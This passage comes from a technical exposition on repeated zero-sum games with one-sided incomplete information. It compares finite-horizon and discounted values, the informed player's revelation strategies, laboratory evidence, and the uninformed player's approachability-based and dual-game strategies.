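v_δ(p) − p(1−p) ≈ p(1−p)·(1−δ)/(4δ) ≈ p(1−p)·(1−δ)/4.

This agrees with the upper bound c·p(1−p) that value iteration used, whose excess over p(1−p) is also about p(1−p)(1−δ)/4.

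The discounted gap has no logarithm because players in the discounted game never get closer to the end. In the T-stage game, the number of remaining stages, n, shrinks, so using the secret reduces later payoffs by less and the stage gains p(1−p)/(4n) grow. About half of the logarithm comes from the last √T stages, which are the last 100 in a game of 10,000.

If we keep only the leading terms, the matching horizon solves (ln T)/T = 1−δ, which gives about 650 stages for δ = 0.99. But terms of order 1/T still matter at this length. In the four-stage game at an even prior, the exact gap is 1/14, or about (ln 4)/(16·4) + 0.2/4, and the remainder stays near 0.2/T in longer games. Including this remainder raises the matching horizon to about 1,000 stages. It also gives a gap of about 0.005 at T = 100, within the earlier bounds of 0.0025 and 0.0057.

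| Even prior | Gap at T = 100 | Gap at δ = 0.99 | Horizon that matches δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domansky–Kreps game | 0.005 | 0.005 | 100 |
| Game B | 0.040 | 0.028 | about 200 |
| Game A | about 0.005 | 0.0006 | about 1,000 |

Game A and the Domansky–Kreps game have nearly the same gap at 100 stages. Replacing the 100-stage game with the discounted game of the same mean length gives the correct gap for the Domansky–Kreps game but underestimates it by almost nine-tenths for Game A.

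The calculation for Game A also gives an upper bound for other two-state games in which u curves downward at least as strongly as some parabola. The stage gain from using the secret is always at most a constant times the size of the belief's movement. The curvature of u makes the loss in each later stage at least a constant times the squared movement. The gap is then at most of order (log T)/T in the T-stage game and at most of order 1−δ in the discounted one. Game B does not meet the curvature condition because its u is flat.

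### When the uninformed player does not see the row

All these rates assume that the uninformed player sees every row. Mertens (1998), in *The speed of convergence in repeated games with incomplete information*, allows general signals about the actions and finds a worst-case gap of order ((ln T)/T)^(1/3). At T = 1,000,000, this expression is 0.024, while 1/√T is 0.001. Hörner and Takahashi point to (1−δ)^(1/3) as the prominent rate in the discounted case with imperfect signals.

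A simple case shows where the cube root comes from. Suppose the uninformed player sees the informed player's row only after choosing one particular column, and choosing that column always lowers their payoff. If they choose it with probability ε at each stage, their average loss is proportional to ε. The informed player can then make more use of the secret, because the uninformed player sees the row only a fraction ε of the time.

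Let m be the amount by which the belief would move if the uninformed player saw the row. The expected squared movement is then εm² per stage. With two states, these sum to at most 1/4 over T stages, so m averages at most about 1/(2√(εT)), and the gain from the secret is of the same order. The uninformed player's loss per stage is therefore of order ε from checking plus 1/√(εT) from the secret. The total is smallest when ε is of order T^(−1/3), which makes both terms of order T^(−1/3). This sketch gives the right power of T but not the logarithm in Mertens's result.

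In the discounted game, the sum of squared weights replaces 1/T, and the same trade-off gives a loss of order (1−δ)^(1/3). The matching horizon is again proportional to 1/(1−δ), up to logarithmic factors, with a constant that depends on the payoffs and on how informative the signals are.

### When the informed player moves first

At the other extreme, Jean-Pierre Ponssard and Shmuel Zamir proved in the 1970s that the gap vanishes if the uninformed player sees the informed player's row at every stage before choosing a column. The non-revealing value has to reflect this order of moves. Let m(q) be the payoff in the averaged matrix at belief q when the informed player picks the row with the best worst case and the uninformed player then picks the column in that row that is worst for the informed player.

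After seeing the row, the uninformed player has a new belief p′ and can hold the expected payoff at that stage to at most m(p′). The beliefs p′ average to the prior p, so the expected payoff is at most cav m(p). This bound holds at every stage, including the first, because the uninformed player sees the row before responding. The informed player can guarantee cav m(p) at every stage by splitting the belief as before. Therefore v_T(p) = v_δ(p) = cav m(p) for every T and every δ.

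In Game C, the informed player's best action in the averaged matrix is a single row, so m equals u. If the informed player moves first, the value at an even prior is 1 for every horizon and every discount factor. If the players move simultaneously, a single stage is worth 2, because playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b earns 2 against every column. In Game A, each row of the averaged matrix contains a zero, so m is zero everywhere. An informed player who moves first therefore earns nothing at any horizon, although the simultaneous game is worth at least 1/4 at the even prior. In games where the informed player moves first, every T matches every δ.

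## The informed player's strategy: how much to reveal, and when

Game B with δ = 0.99 and Game B with 200 stages have almost the same value, but the informed player plays them differently. From an even prior, the first row played shifts the belief about twice as far in the discounted game as in the 200-stage game. In the 200-stage game, the shifts then grow as the end approaches, while in the discounted game their size depends only on the current belief.

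### Why a discounted player cannot wait

By the earlier recursions, the informed player's optimal lottery in the discounted game depends only on the state and the belief, so the strategy is called stationary. In the T-stage game, the lottery also depends on the number of stages left.

An informed player who follows a stationary rule cannot hide the secret now and use it later. Suppose the player ignores the secret in Game A at belief 1/2. The belief stays at 1/2, so the player ignores the secret at every later stage too and earns 1/4 per stage. But v_δ(1/2) is above 1/4 for every δ below 1, so an optimal player must reveal something at the first stage.

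*Player Type Distributions as State Variables and Information Revelation* requires the value to be differentiable before the belief can replace the history. Li and Shamma (2017), in *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games*, state without this condition that the informed player can rely on the belief.

Finding the exact stationary rule is hard, so Li and Shamma approximate it. At each belief, the informed player solves a linear program for the discounted game cut off after m stages, uses only the first lottery in the solution, updates the belief and starts again. The loss shrinks exponentially as m grows. For payoffs between 0 and 1, it is at most 2δ^m/(1−δ), by a standard bound from dynamic programming. Keeping this bound below 0.01 takes m = 9 at δ = 0.5 but m = 73 at δ = 0.9. The program for Game A roughly doubles in size with each stage, so the method suits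 impatient players.

### Full disclosure in Game A

From an even prior in Game A, a player who aims for a stage payoff of x plays Top in state a and Bottom in state b with probability 2x each. The discounted value is the largest possible

(1−δ)x + δ·v_δ(2x).

The slope argument behind the short formula for v_δ showed that full disclosure, x = 1/2, is optimal for δ up to 1/3. It is never optimal above 1/3. Suppose the informed player holds back slightly and chooses x = 1/2 − h. The payoff in the present stage falls by h, which lowers the discounted total by (1−δ)h. The uninformed player still gives the less likely state a probability of 2h. When one state is rare, the informed player can bluff for a long time, so the later stages are worth almost 2h. They add about 2δh to the total, which exceeds the loss when δ is above 1/3.

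In the discounted game with δ = 1/3, all the later stages together count half as much as the present one. In the T-stage game, each later stage counts as much as the present one, so it is never optimal to disclose everything from an even belief before the last stage.

With δ = 1/2, the later stages together weigh as much as the present one, as at the start of the two-stage game. In that game, the informed player hides the secret completely in the first stage and uses it in the second. The discounted player has no last stage and must reveal part of the secret immediately.

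### Patient players in Game A

For patient players, the earlier calculation of the gap in Game A also gives the amount of revelation. With r stages still to come, the player aims for a stage payoff of about

p(1−p) + p(1−p)/(2r).

In the discounted game, the excess over the non-revealing payoff is about p(1−p)(1−δ)/(2δ) at every stage. This matches the excess in the finite-horizon game with r stages to come when r = δ/(1−δ), the expected number of later stages in a game that continues with probability δ after each stage. A player with δ = 0.99 therefore uses the secret at every stage as much as a finite-horizon player with 99 stages to come. When p = 1/2, this player picks Top with probability 0.5025 in state a and 0.4975 in state b.

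In the 100-stage game the informed player begins revealing information at about the same pace as in the discounted game with δ = 0.99, then speeds up. The product p(1−p) measures how much remains hidden, since it is largest at p = 1/2 and zero when the uninformed player is certain. With r stages remaining in the finite game, its expected value falls by a fraction of about 1/(4r²) per stage. When ten stages remain, it has fallen by only about 2.4% in total, so nearly all the revealing happens in the last ten stages. In the discounted game the fraction is (1−δ)²/(4δ²) at every stage. At δ = 0.99 this is about one part in 39,000, and the expected value of p(1−p) takes about 27,000 stages to halve.

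The formula does not show the irregularities in short games. *Using or Hiding Private Information?* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2011) lists the optimal strategies in Game A for up to five stages. With five stages and an even prior, the player hides the secret completely at the first stage and then plays the optimal four-stage strategy, which starts by revealing a little.

### A coin-flipping strategy for Game B

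In Game B, the exact solution for T stages has a simple interpretation when T is odd and the two states are equally likely. In state a, the informed player picks at random a sequence of T rows in which Top has the majority, and in state b, one in which Bottom has the majority. The player then follows that sequence to the end.

For three stages, the sequences for state a are Top-Top-Top, Bottom-Top-Top, Top-Bottom-Top and Top-Top-Bottom. Three of the four begin with Top, so an opening Top raises the belief in state a from 1/2 to 3/4. A second Top guarantees a Top majority and so reveals the state. If the second row is Bottom, the belief returns to 1/2 and the last row reveals the state.

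Since the two states are equally likely, each of the eight sequences has probability 1/8. To the uninformed player the rows look like fair coin flips, and the belief in state a is the probability that Top will be played in a majority of the stages. Each row therefore moves the belief by the optimal step in the recursion for Game B. At any prior F_T(k), the same method works with "at most k Bottoms" in place of the majority.

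With r stages still to come, each row the informed player chooses moves the uninformed player's belief p by about φ(p)/√r. A single move therefore changes the belief little when many stages remain, but it can change it a lot near the end if the state is still in doubt. The state is always revealed by the end of the last stage, and sometimes earlier.

The discounted game has no last flip. The step there is

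φ(p)·√(2(1−δ)),

slightly larger if δ is not very close to 1. It changes only when the belief changes.

### One hundred stages against δ = 0.99

At an even belief in Game B, the discounted player with δ = 0.99 moves the belief by about 0.056. The player in the 100-stage game moves it by 0.040 at the start, by 0.056 when about 50 stages remain, and by 0.126 when ten remain. At any given belief, the finite-horizon player therefore reveals information more slowly than the discounted player until about 50 stages remain, and faster after that.

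In Game A the two paces agree when 99 stages are still to come, but in Game B they agree at about 50. In Game A, what the informed player loses by moving the belief depends on the total weight of the later stages. In Game B, moving the belief uses up only part of the secret, and the value of the rest depends on the squares of the weights. At stage t, with weight w_t, the best step is about w_t·φ(p)/√R_t, where R_t is the sum of the squared weights from stage t on. The ratio R_t/w_t² is the number of stages left in the T-stage game, and about 1/(2(1−δ)), or 50, in the discounted game.

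To measure how much the informed player has revealed by a given stage, let z be the point of the standard normal distribution with probability p to its left. With an even prior, the variance of z after t stages is about t/(T−t) in the T-stage game. In the discounted game, each stage moves z up or down by about √(2(1−δ)) and also pushes it away from zero by about (1−δ)|z|, so the variance after t stages is about e^(2(1−δ)t) − 1. The table uses these formulas to estimate the chance that the uninformed player is at least 95% sure of one of the states.

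| After stage | 25 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game B, T = 100 | 0.4% | 10% | 34% | 58% | 100% | – |
| Game B, δ = 0.99 | 4% | 21% | 38% | 46% | 52% | 82% |

The finite-horizon player starts to reveal faster than the discounted player at about stage 50 but catches up only at about stage 80, because the discounted player has revealed more by stage 50.

### Where the belief settles

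The belief is a martingale between 0 and 1, so it converges. *Player Type Distributions as State Variables and Information Revelation* characterizes its possible limits in the discounted game by the value of information in the one-stage game. This value, v_1(p) − u(p), is how much knowing the state raises the payoff of a single stage.

Suppose u is smooth and the belief settles at p. The informed player's rows then hardly depend on the state, so the stage payoffs approach u(p), and the rest of the game is worth u(p). If v_1(p) is above u(p), the player can use the secret with a small probability ε. This raises the present stage's payoff in proportion to ε. It also moves the belief in proportion to ε, but that lowers later payoffs only in proportion to ε². For small ε the gain exceeds the loss, so the belief cannot have settled at p. If u has a kink at p, the later loss may also be proportional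 to ε, and this argument fails.

In Game A, v_1(p) is the smaller of p and 1−p, which exceeds p(1−p) at every belief strictly between 0 and 1. The belief can therefore converge only to 0 or 1, so the uninformed player eventually learns the secret for every δ below 1.

In the undiscounted version of Game A, where only the long-run average payoff matters, never revealing the secret is optimal because any leak would lower the payoff in all later stages. A player with δ = 0.99 instead leaks a little at each stage, which brings a small immediate gain and lowers later payoffs, most of which carry little weight. At stage 27,000 the player still looks only about a hundred stages ahead, so the same small leak is worthwhile again. In the undiscounted game, this strategy would earn a long-run average of zero, although never revealing guarantees p(1−p). As δ approaches 1, the leak becomes so slow that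 play in any fixed number of opening stages approaches the non-revealing strategy.

Game C is different because part of the secret can stay hidden forever. Its one-stage value is the smallest of 4p, 4(1−p) and 2. This equals u(p) when p is at most 1/4 or at least 3/4, so at these beliefs the informed player gains nothing in a single stage from using the information, and the belief may stay there.

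From an even prior in Game C, suppose the first row matches the state with probability s, where s is at least 3/4. The first stage pays 4s−2 and the later stages pay 4(1−s) each, so the discounted total is

(1−δ)(4s−2) + 4δ(1−s).

If δ is below 1/2, the informed player's payoff rises with the signal's accuracy s, so full disclosure is best. If δ is above 1/2, the payoff falls as s rises above 3/4, and s = 3/4 is best because a less accurate signal would earn less now and no more later. The player then keeps playing the same row and reveals nothing further. Choosing s = 3/4 is also optimal in every T-stage game with three or more stages. With two stages, any s from 1/2 to 1 does equally well if the player uses the secret fully at the second stage.

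A patient informed player in Game C therefore reveals part of the secret once and then stops, under either way of adding up payoffs. This matches the undiscounted game with a fixed state, where the informed player has an optimal strategy that reveals information only at the first stage (*Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*).

### Strategies for uncertain stage weights

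An exactly optimal strategy can do badly if the player is slightly wrong about the weights on the stages. In the ten-stage version of Game A, hiding the secret until the tenth and last stage earns 0.275. If the game is instead discounted with δ = 0.9, the same plan earns about 0.172, less than the 0.25 from never using the secret.

Neyman announces, without proof, strategies for these games that are meant to avoid such losses. Each is nearly optimal for all weight sequences close to a given one, where the distance between two sequences is their largest difference at any single stage. Neyman also requires the payoff that a strategy guarantees to be nearly the same for all the sequences it covers.

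Two sequences can be close in this sense and yet put much of their weight on different stages. Suppose the first five stages have weight 0.1 each, and the other half of the weight is spread evenly over either the next thousand stages or the next million. The weights then differ by less than 0.0005 at every stage, although the second game lasts about a thousand times longer. A single strategy that is nearly optimal in both games therefore cannot depend on when the game ends.

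Neyman's proof for stochastic games suggests a strategy for the informed player. In that proof, the player treats the distant stages as a single payoff at the end of a short opening, plays the opening nearly optimally, and then switches to a strategy that works for all long horizons. In games with incomplete information, the informed player can count the stages that carry the last half of the total weight as a payoff of half of cav u at the belief reached by the end of the opening. From then on, the splitting strategy guarantees cav u at that belief in every stage, whatever the weights.

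In Game A, the player with five early stages should use the secret cautiously even at the fifth. An extra payoff of y adds 0.1y at that stage but reduces later payoffs by 0.5·y²/(p(1−p)), so the best y is p(1−p)/10. At p = 1/2, the player picks Top with probability 0.55 in state a and 0.45 in state b, and ignores the secret from the sixth stage on.

### How people use the secret in the laboratory

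Jacquemet and Koessler tested the finite-horizon predictions at the University of Strasbourg in 2007. Each subject kept the same role and partner throughout. Every pair played 20 repeated games, four of each length from one to five stages, always with an even prior. The partners saw each other's moves during a game and learned the state and their payoffs when it ended. After the session, subjects received one euro per point, averaged over three games drawn at random.

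In the main treatment, 33 pairs played Game A with all payoffs multiplied by ten. In a control treatment, neither player knew the state. Another 11 pairs played a rescaled Game C, and 12 pairs played a game in which the informed player should always use their private information. No treatment used discounting, so the experiment did not test stationary play.

The table shows how often informed subjects in Game A played the row that matches the state, with the optimal frequency in brackets. The optimal frequencies for the middle stages are averages over the possible histories, calculated from the optimal strategies.

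| Length of game | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Average payoff (value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% (100%) | | | | | 4.62 (5.00) |
| 2 | 89% (50%) | 98% (100%) | | | | 3.14 (3.75) |
| 3 | 79% (50–67%) | 87% (50–67%) | 95% (100%) | | | 3.53 (3.33) |
| 4 | 73% (57%) | 73% (57%) | 89% (57%) | 98% (100%) | | 3.09 (3.21) |
| 5 | 58% (50%) | 71% (57%) | 74% (57%) | 85% (57%) | 98% (100%) | 2.65 (3.07) |

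Subjects almost always used the secret at the last stage, as they should. Before that they used it too much, but they were rightly more cautious at the start of longer games and less cautious as the end approached. Jacquemet and Koessler take 50% as the only optimal frequency of use in the first two stages of the three-stage game, but any frequency up to 67% at the first stage can be part of an optimal plan, so the overuse at that stage is smaller than their benchmark implies.

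The mistake lowered payoffs most in the two-stage game, where the shortfall in the average payoff is significant at the 5% level. A player who matches the state 89% of the time at the first stage can guarantee only about 2.8 points per stage, compared with 3.75 for optimal play. Subjects earned 3.14, which suggests that their opponents did not take full advantage. Nick Feltovich had earlier found the same overuse of information and low payoffs in a two-stage experiment with this game.

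Informed subjects overused their information but still earned more than players in the control treatment at every game length, although the evidence for two and four stages is significant only at the 10% level. Overuse could have hurt them, since a player who always matches the state in a five-stage game earns only 1 point per stage against an alert opponent. With five stages, their payoff was statistically indistinguishable from the 2.5 points they could have guaranteed by ignoring the information. The journal version of *Using or Hiding Private Information?* is more cautious than the working paper about the numerical match with theory, but it confirms that the value of information was never negative and fell as the number of stages increased.

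In the game where the secret is always worth using, subjects matched the state at least 94% of the time. In the rescaled Game C with three or more stages, they matched it 66% to 89% of the time before the last stage, close to the optimal 75%.

These averages do not show whether subjects in Game C followed the optimal plan, in which the informed player draws a row once and keeps it. A player who makes a fresh draw at every stage also matches the state 75% of the time, but gradually reveals the secret. According to Jacquemet and Koessler's counts of past moves, the informed player had played the same row throughout in about 64% of the histories that contained at least two row choices, compared with 100% under the optimal plan and about 51% under fresh draws. Many subjects therefore chose roughly the right frequency but did not keep the row they had drawn.

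## The uninformed player's strategy: playing well without knowing the belief

The arguments for the upper bounds on v_T and v_δ allow the uninformed player to know the informed player's strategy and reply to the belief. In actual play, the uninformed player can only guess that strategy, and the informed player can exploit a wrong guess.

Suppose that in Game A the uninformed player expects the informed player's row to match the state with probability 3/4 at every stage. Each Top then triples the odds the uninformed player assigns to state a, and each Bottom divides them by three. When the belief in state a is p, the uninformed player chooses Right with probability p. If the state is b, the informed player can open with three Tops, which raise the belief in state a to 27/28, and then alternate Bottom and Top. Each Bottom earns 27/28 on average and lowers the belief to 9/10, and the next Top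 earns nothing but restores the belief to 27/28. The informed player's average payoff approaches about 0.48, although the long-run value of the game is only 1/4. The mirror-image strategy achieves the same payoff in state a.

### A ceiling for each state

A safe strategy must not depend on a guess about the opponent. The uninformed player sees the row and column played at each stage, so they can work out that stage's payoff in every state without knowing the true state. They can therefore try to limit the payoff in all states at once. If they keep the average payoff in every state k at or below a ceiling ℓ_k, the expected payoff is at most Σ_k p(k)ℓ_k, whatever the informed player does.

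The informed player can guarantee cav u(q) at every prior q, so a list of ceilings is achievable only if Σ_k q(k)ℓ_k ≥ cav u(q) for every q. To be good enough at the actual prior p, the ceilings should also satisfy Σ_k p(k)ℓ_k = cav u(p). Together, the two conditions describe a tangent to cav u at p. With two states, this is a straight line that touches the curve at p and never falls below it. Its height at the right end, where state a is certain, is the ceiling for state a, and its height at the left end is the ceiling for state b.

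In Game A, the tangent at p gives ceilings of (1−p)² for state a and p² for state b. At the even prior, both are 1/4. If state a has probability 1/4, they are 9/16 and 1/16, so the uninformed player accepts a higher ceiling in the unlikely state to get a lower one in the likely state. In Game B, both ceilings are 0 at every prior. In Game C, both are 1 at the even prior. At p = 1/4, where cav u has a kink, the player can choose any pair on the line segment between (1, 1) and (4, 0).

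### Blackwell's theorem and Kohlberg's strategy

It remains to show that a player can respect all the ceilings together. In 1956 David Blackwell studied games in which each stage's payoff is a vector, and asked when one player can force the average payoff towards a target set whatever the opponent does. For a convex target, the player can do this exactly when every point A outside the target meets the following condition. Let B be the point of the target nearest to A, and draw the line through B perpendicular to AB (a plane, if there are three states). The player must have a mixed action for which every row gives an expected payoff on the line or on the opposite side of it from A. Using that action whenever the average is at A pulls the average back towards the target.

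Here the target consists of all vectors at or below the ceilings. Let e_k be the amount by which the average payoff in state k exceeds its ceiling, or zero if it does not. Dividing these overshoots by their sum gives numbers q(k) that add up to one, like a belief. Blackwell's condition then asks for a mixed action y with

Σ_k q(k)·G_k(i, y) ≤ Σ_k q(k)·ℓ_k for every row i,

where G_k(i, y) is the expected payoff in state k. The optimal action for the averaged matrix at q achieves this, because it keeps the left side at or below u(q), and the tangent lies on or above u everywhere.

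According to Renault, Elon Kohlberg showed in 1975 that this gives the uninformed player an optimal strategy for the long game. At each stage the player does the following.

1. Work out the average payoff so far in each state.
2. Subtract the ceilings, and count negative results as zero.
3. If every overshoot is zero, play anything. Otherwise, scale the overshoots so that they add up to one, and play the optimal action for the averaged matrix at that "belief".

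The working belief q measures which state's payoff most needs reducing, not how likely each state is. In Renault's version, the player records the payoffs of the columns they actually drew. They can instead record the expected payoffs under their own lottery, as below, which removes the randomness of the draw and makes the strategy depend only on the rows played. Gilpin and Sandholm point out that finding the action in the third step requires solving only one linear program per stage.

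### Four stages of Game A

At the even prior, both ceilings are 1/4. When the uninformed player's working belief is q, they choose Left with probability 1−q. The expected payoff from Top is then 1−q in state a and 0 in state b, and the expected payoff from Bottom is 0 in state a and q in state b. Suppose the informed player alternates between the rows and the uninformed player chooses Left with probability 1/2 in the first stage.

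| Stage | Probability of Left | Row | Average so far, state a | Average so far, state b | Next working belief in a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Top | 0.500 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Bottom | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | Top | 0.500 | 0.333 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | Bottom | 0.375 | 0.438 | 2/5 |

After the third stage, for example, the overshoots are 1/4 in state a and 1/12 in state b, so the working belief puts probability 3/4 on state a. The averages are still well above 1/4 after four stages, but both fall towards it.

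If the informed player always plays Top instead, the uninformed player alternates between an even lottery and playing Right for certain. The average in state a then runs 1/2, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4, 3/10, 1/4 and so on. The steering trick that earned 0.48 also fails in the long run, because it would have to keep the average in state b above its ceiling.

### How fast the overshoot shrinks

The same proof covers both ways of adding up payoffs. Let stage t have weight w_t, let W_t be the sum of the weights up to stage t, and let A_t be the weighted average of the payoff vectors so far. Write D_t for W_t times the distance from A_t to the target. If B is the target point nearest to A_t and g is the next payoff vector, then

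D_(t+1)² ≤ ‖W_t(A_t − B) + w_(t+1)(g − B)‖²

= D_t² + 2W_t·w_(t+1)·(A_t − B)·(g − B) + w_(t+1)²·‖g − B‖².

Blackwell's condition makes the middle term zero or negative. It also means the lines from B to A_t and from B to g form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so g is at least as far from A_t as from B. If no payoff vector is longer than M, the distance from g to A_t is at most 2M, and so is the distance from g to B. Each stage therefore adds at most 4M²w_t² to the squared total, and at the end the average lies within 2M·√(Σ_t w_t²) of the target.

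The expected payoff exceeds cav u(p) by at most the overshoots averaged with weights p(k), and this average is no larger than the distance. With the sums of squared weights found earlier, the uninformed player can therefore hold the payoff in the T-stage and discounted games, respectively, to

cav u(p) + 2M/√T and cav u(p) + 2M·√((1−δ)/(1+δ)).

One can replace 2M by the largest distance between two payoff vectors, which is √2 in Game A. The guarantees are then 0.14 above the limit for T = 100 and 0.10 above it for δ = 0.99.

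In the T-stage game, the player tracks the plain average, which does not depend on T, so one strategy meets the first bound at every horizon. Restarting an optimal T-stage strategy leaves an error that does not vanish as play continues. For the second bound, the player tracks an average that gives stage t weight (1−δ)δ^(t−1), so the player must know δ.

### The dual game

Kohlberg's strategy is optimal only in the limit. To find exact strategies for a given T or δ, Bernard De Meyer introduced the dual game in 1996, which Sorin (2010), in *Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, sets out in detail. It starts with a list of ceilings ℓ instead of a prior. The informed player chooses the state, and the payoff is the usual one minus the ceiling for that state. Its value is

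w(ℓ) = max over p of [ v(p) − Σ_k p(k)ℓ_k ],

where v is v_T or v_δ. This is the amount by which the player must raise all the ceilings to make them achievable, so a list is achievable if w(ℓ) ≤ 0.

One can also recover the original value from the dual one:

v(p) = min over ℓ of [ w(ℓ) + Σ_k p(k)ℓ_k ].

The left side cannot be larger, because a strategy that keeps the payoff in every state k within ℓ_k + w(ℓ) gives an expected payoff of at most the bracket at prior p. Equality holds because an optimal strategy at prior p has a worst payoff in each state, and these worst payoffs average to v(p) under p. The same strategy guarantees that the payoff in each state never exceeds them, so they are achievable as upper bounds. The uninformed player can therefore start the dual game from a tangent to v_T or v_δ instead of a tangent to cav u.

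During play, the current ceilings replace the belief as the state variable. Write G(i, y) for the vector of payoffs in the different states when row i meets the lottery y. The two recursions are

(T+1)·w_(T+1)(ℓ) = min over y, max over i of T·w_T( ((T+1)ℓ − G(i, y)) / T ),

w_δ(ℓ) = min over y, max over i of δ·w_δ( (ℓ − (1−δ)G(i, y)) / δ ).

In both games, the player subtracts what the stage has used up in each state and turns the remainder into a ceiling for the remaining stages. In the discounted game those stages have total weight δ, so the player divides the remainder by δ. At δ = 0.9, for example, a remainder of 0.18 becomes a ceiling of 0.2. If a stage uses up none of the ceiling, the ceiling grows by a factor of 1/δ. Li and Shamma use the same recursion with the signs reversed and call the vector the "anti-discounted regret". Neither formula includes the probability of the row, so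 the player must know which row was played but not how likely it was in each state.

Game A has value 1/3 at the even prior both with three stages and with δ = 1/3, and in both cases the ceilings are 1/3 and 1/3. The uninformed player opens with an even lottery in both games, but then plays them differently:

- With three stages, the total allowance is 1 in each state. After an opening Top, 1/2 remains in state a and 1 in state b, and the best lottery is even again. At the last stage the player chooses Right after two Tops, Left after two Bottoms, and an even lottery otherwise.
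- With δ = 1/3, the first stage has weight 2/3, so an opening Top uses up the whole ceiling for state a. The ceiling for state b rises to 1, which no stage can exceed. The player chooses Right forever after Top and Left forever after Bottom.

Sorin gives another reason to prefer ceilings to beliefs. A single row can move the belief to 0 or 1, but with many stages left it changes the ceilings only slightly. Rida Laraki used this to treat the long dual game as a game in continuous time, whose value is the maximum of u(p) − Σ_k p(k)ℓ_k over p. Translating this value back to the original game gives cav u, which proves the limit without tracking the belief.

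### Two strategies simple enough to play by hand

In Game B the finite-horizon recursion has an exact solution that, like the informed player's, uses coin flips. Suppose there are 100 stages and the prior is even. Before each stage, the uninformed player counts the Bottoms played so far and imagines one fair coin flip for each stage after this one. Let q be the probability that the Bottoms and the heads total at most 49. The uninformed player then uses the optimal action for belief q, which is Left with probability (2−q)/4. If the informed player opens with Top, q rises from 0.50 to 0.54.

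To see why this works, let m be 50 minus the number of Bottoms so far, and let H be the number of heads when a fair coin is flipped once for each remaining stage, including the current one. The total allowance left is twice the expected value of max(H−m, 0) in state a and twice that of max(m−H, 0) in state b. A Top yields 1−q in state a and −q in state b, and a Bottom yields the negatives of these amounts. Each allowance falls by the payoff in its state. Both allowances start at 3.98 and never fall below zero, so the average payoff is at most 0.0398, which is the value of the game. In state a, the informed player earns this amount with any sequence of rows that contains at most 50 Bottoms.

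For Game A with discounting, the uninformed player can keep a single number q, which starts at the prior probability of state a. They choose Left with probability

1/2 + (1/2 − q)/√δ,

cut off at 0 and 1. After Top they divide q by √δ, and after Bottom they divide 1−q by √δ, with 1 as the upper limit in both cases.

The ceilings behind this rule are c(1−q)² for state a and cq² for state b, where c = (1+√δ)/(2√δ). After Top, nothing is subtracted from the ceiling for state b, so it grows to cq²/δ = cq′², where q′ is the new q. The ceiling for state a falls to c(1−q′)². The ceilings keep this form, or end up higher where a cutoff applies, so they never become negative. The payoff in each state therefore stays within its starting ceiling, and the expected payoff is at most c·p(1−p), the same bound as in value iteration.

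### Computing strategies for other games

For a fixed horizon, Li and Shamma find an exact strategy with one linear program. Its variables are a lottery for every sequence of past rows and a payoff ceiling ℓ_k for every state k. The program minimizes Σ_k p(k)ℓ_k, subject to no complete sequence of rows yielding more than ℓ_k in state k.

Their example is a network with two channels of capacity 3 and 1. Only the network knows which channel has which capacity, and an attacker can block a channel at cost 1 or just watch. The attacker's program for three stages has 23 variables, and the value of the game, measured as the network's total throughput plus the attacker's costs, is 6.57. The attacker first blocks each channel with probability 1/2. If the network uses channel 1 first, the attacker blocks it next with probability 0.54, only slightly more than before. If the network uses the same channel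 twice, the attacker blocks it with probability 0.68 and watches with probability 0.28.

For the discounted game, the uninformed player first truncates the horizon and solves a program for the starting ceilings. At every stage, the player then solves a program for a shortened dual game, uses its first lottery, and updates and rescales the ceilings. The error bound is the same as for the informed player, so the method suits small δ. This bound assumes exact starting ceilings. Using approximate ones adds an error that also shrinks exponentially as the truncated game gets longer. In the network game with δ = 0.3, the starting ceilings are 2.24 in both states.

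Kamble, Loiseau and Walrand (2016), in *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach to Repeated Games with Vector Losses*, compute the whole frontier of achievable lists of ceilings, meaning those in which no ceiling can be lowered without raising another. In Game A, the frontier approaches the curve √ℓ_a + √ℓ_b = 1 as the players become very patient. Given a frontier for the later stages, the player picks a lottery for the present stage and, for each possible row, a point on that frontier to aim for next. The best combinations form a new frontier. From any starting guess, each repetition of this step multiplies the distance to the true frontier by at most δ, as in value iteration for v_δ.

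Kamble and colleagues approximate the frontier numerically by a surface with finitely many corners. At δ = 0.9, with total payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, computing a strategy within 0.01 of optimal takes a grid of about 10,000 steps, which means solving about 20,000 linear programs per round when there are two states. As δ approaches 1, the amount of computation grows only polynomially, whereas Li and Shamma's programs grow exponentially. However, Kamble and colleagues' computation grows exponentially with the number of states.

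### What one strategy for all patient games costs

A player who does not know T or δ can always use Kohlberg's strategy with the plain average. Its guarantee carries over to discounting because a discounted payoff is a weighted average of plain averages. Averaging the bounds 2M/√n with the weights given earlier gives a bound of about 1.77M·√(1−δ). The version that tracks the discounted average, which requires knowing δ, has a bound of about 1.41M·√(1−δ), so not knowing δ worsens the bound by only about a quarter.

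The loss compared with exact strategies can be much larger. In Game A, an opponent who alternates Top and Bottom, as in the table above, never uses the secret. After each Top, however, the working belief leans towards state a, Right becomes more likely, and the next Bottom earns more than it should. Over 100 stages this opponent averages about 0.276, while the value is about 0.255. The opponent's excess over 1/4 shrinks like 1/(4√T), far more slowly than the value's excess. With δ = 0.99 the same opponent gets about 0.273 against the plain-average rule, while the rule based on √δ limits the payoff to at most 0.2507.

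In Game B the true gap shrinks like 1/√T, so Kohlberg's strategy at least has the right rate. Each stage adds at most 1 to the sum of the squared total overshoots, so the strategy concedes at most 1/√T, compared with a value of about 0.4/√T at the even prior.

Kamble and colleagues find a similar shortfall in a related problem, prediction with expert advice and discounted losses. There, the widely used Hedge algorithm, which shifts weight towards the experts with the smallest past losses, sometimes does significantly worse than strategies computed for the given discount factor.

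A strategy designed for the wrong δ can do far worse than one designed for the true δ. Under the optimal strategy for δ = 1/3 in Game A, the uninformed player plays Left forever after an opening Bottom. If the true δ is 0.9, the informed player in state a can open with Bottom, play Top from then on, and earn 0.9.

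## Two-sided secrets, changing states and limits that fail to exist

In the basic model, chance draws the state once, it never changes, and only one player learns it. Then v_T and v_δ both approach cav u, and each player has one strategy that works in all long games. In games that break an assumption, some of these results can fail, even if both players have the same horizon or the same δ.

### When both players have a secret

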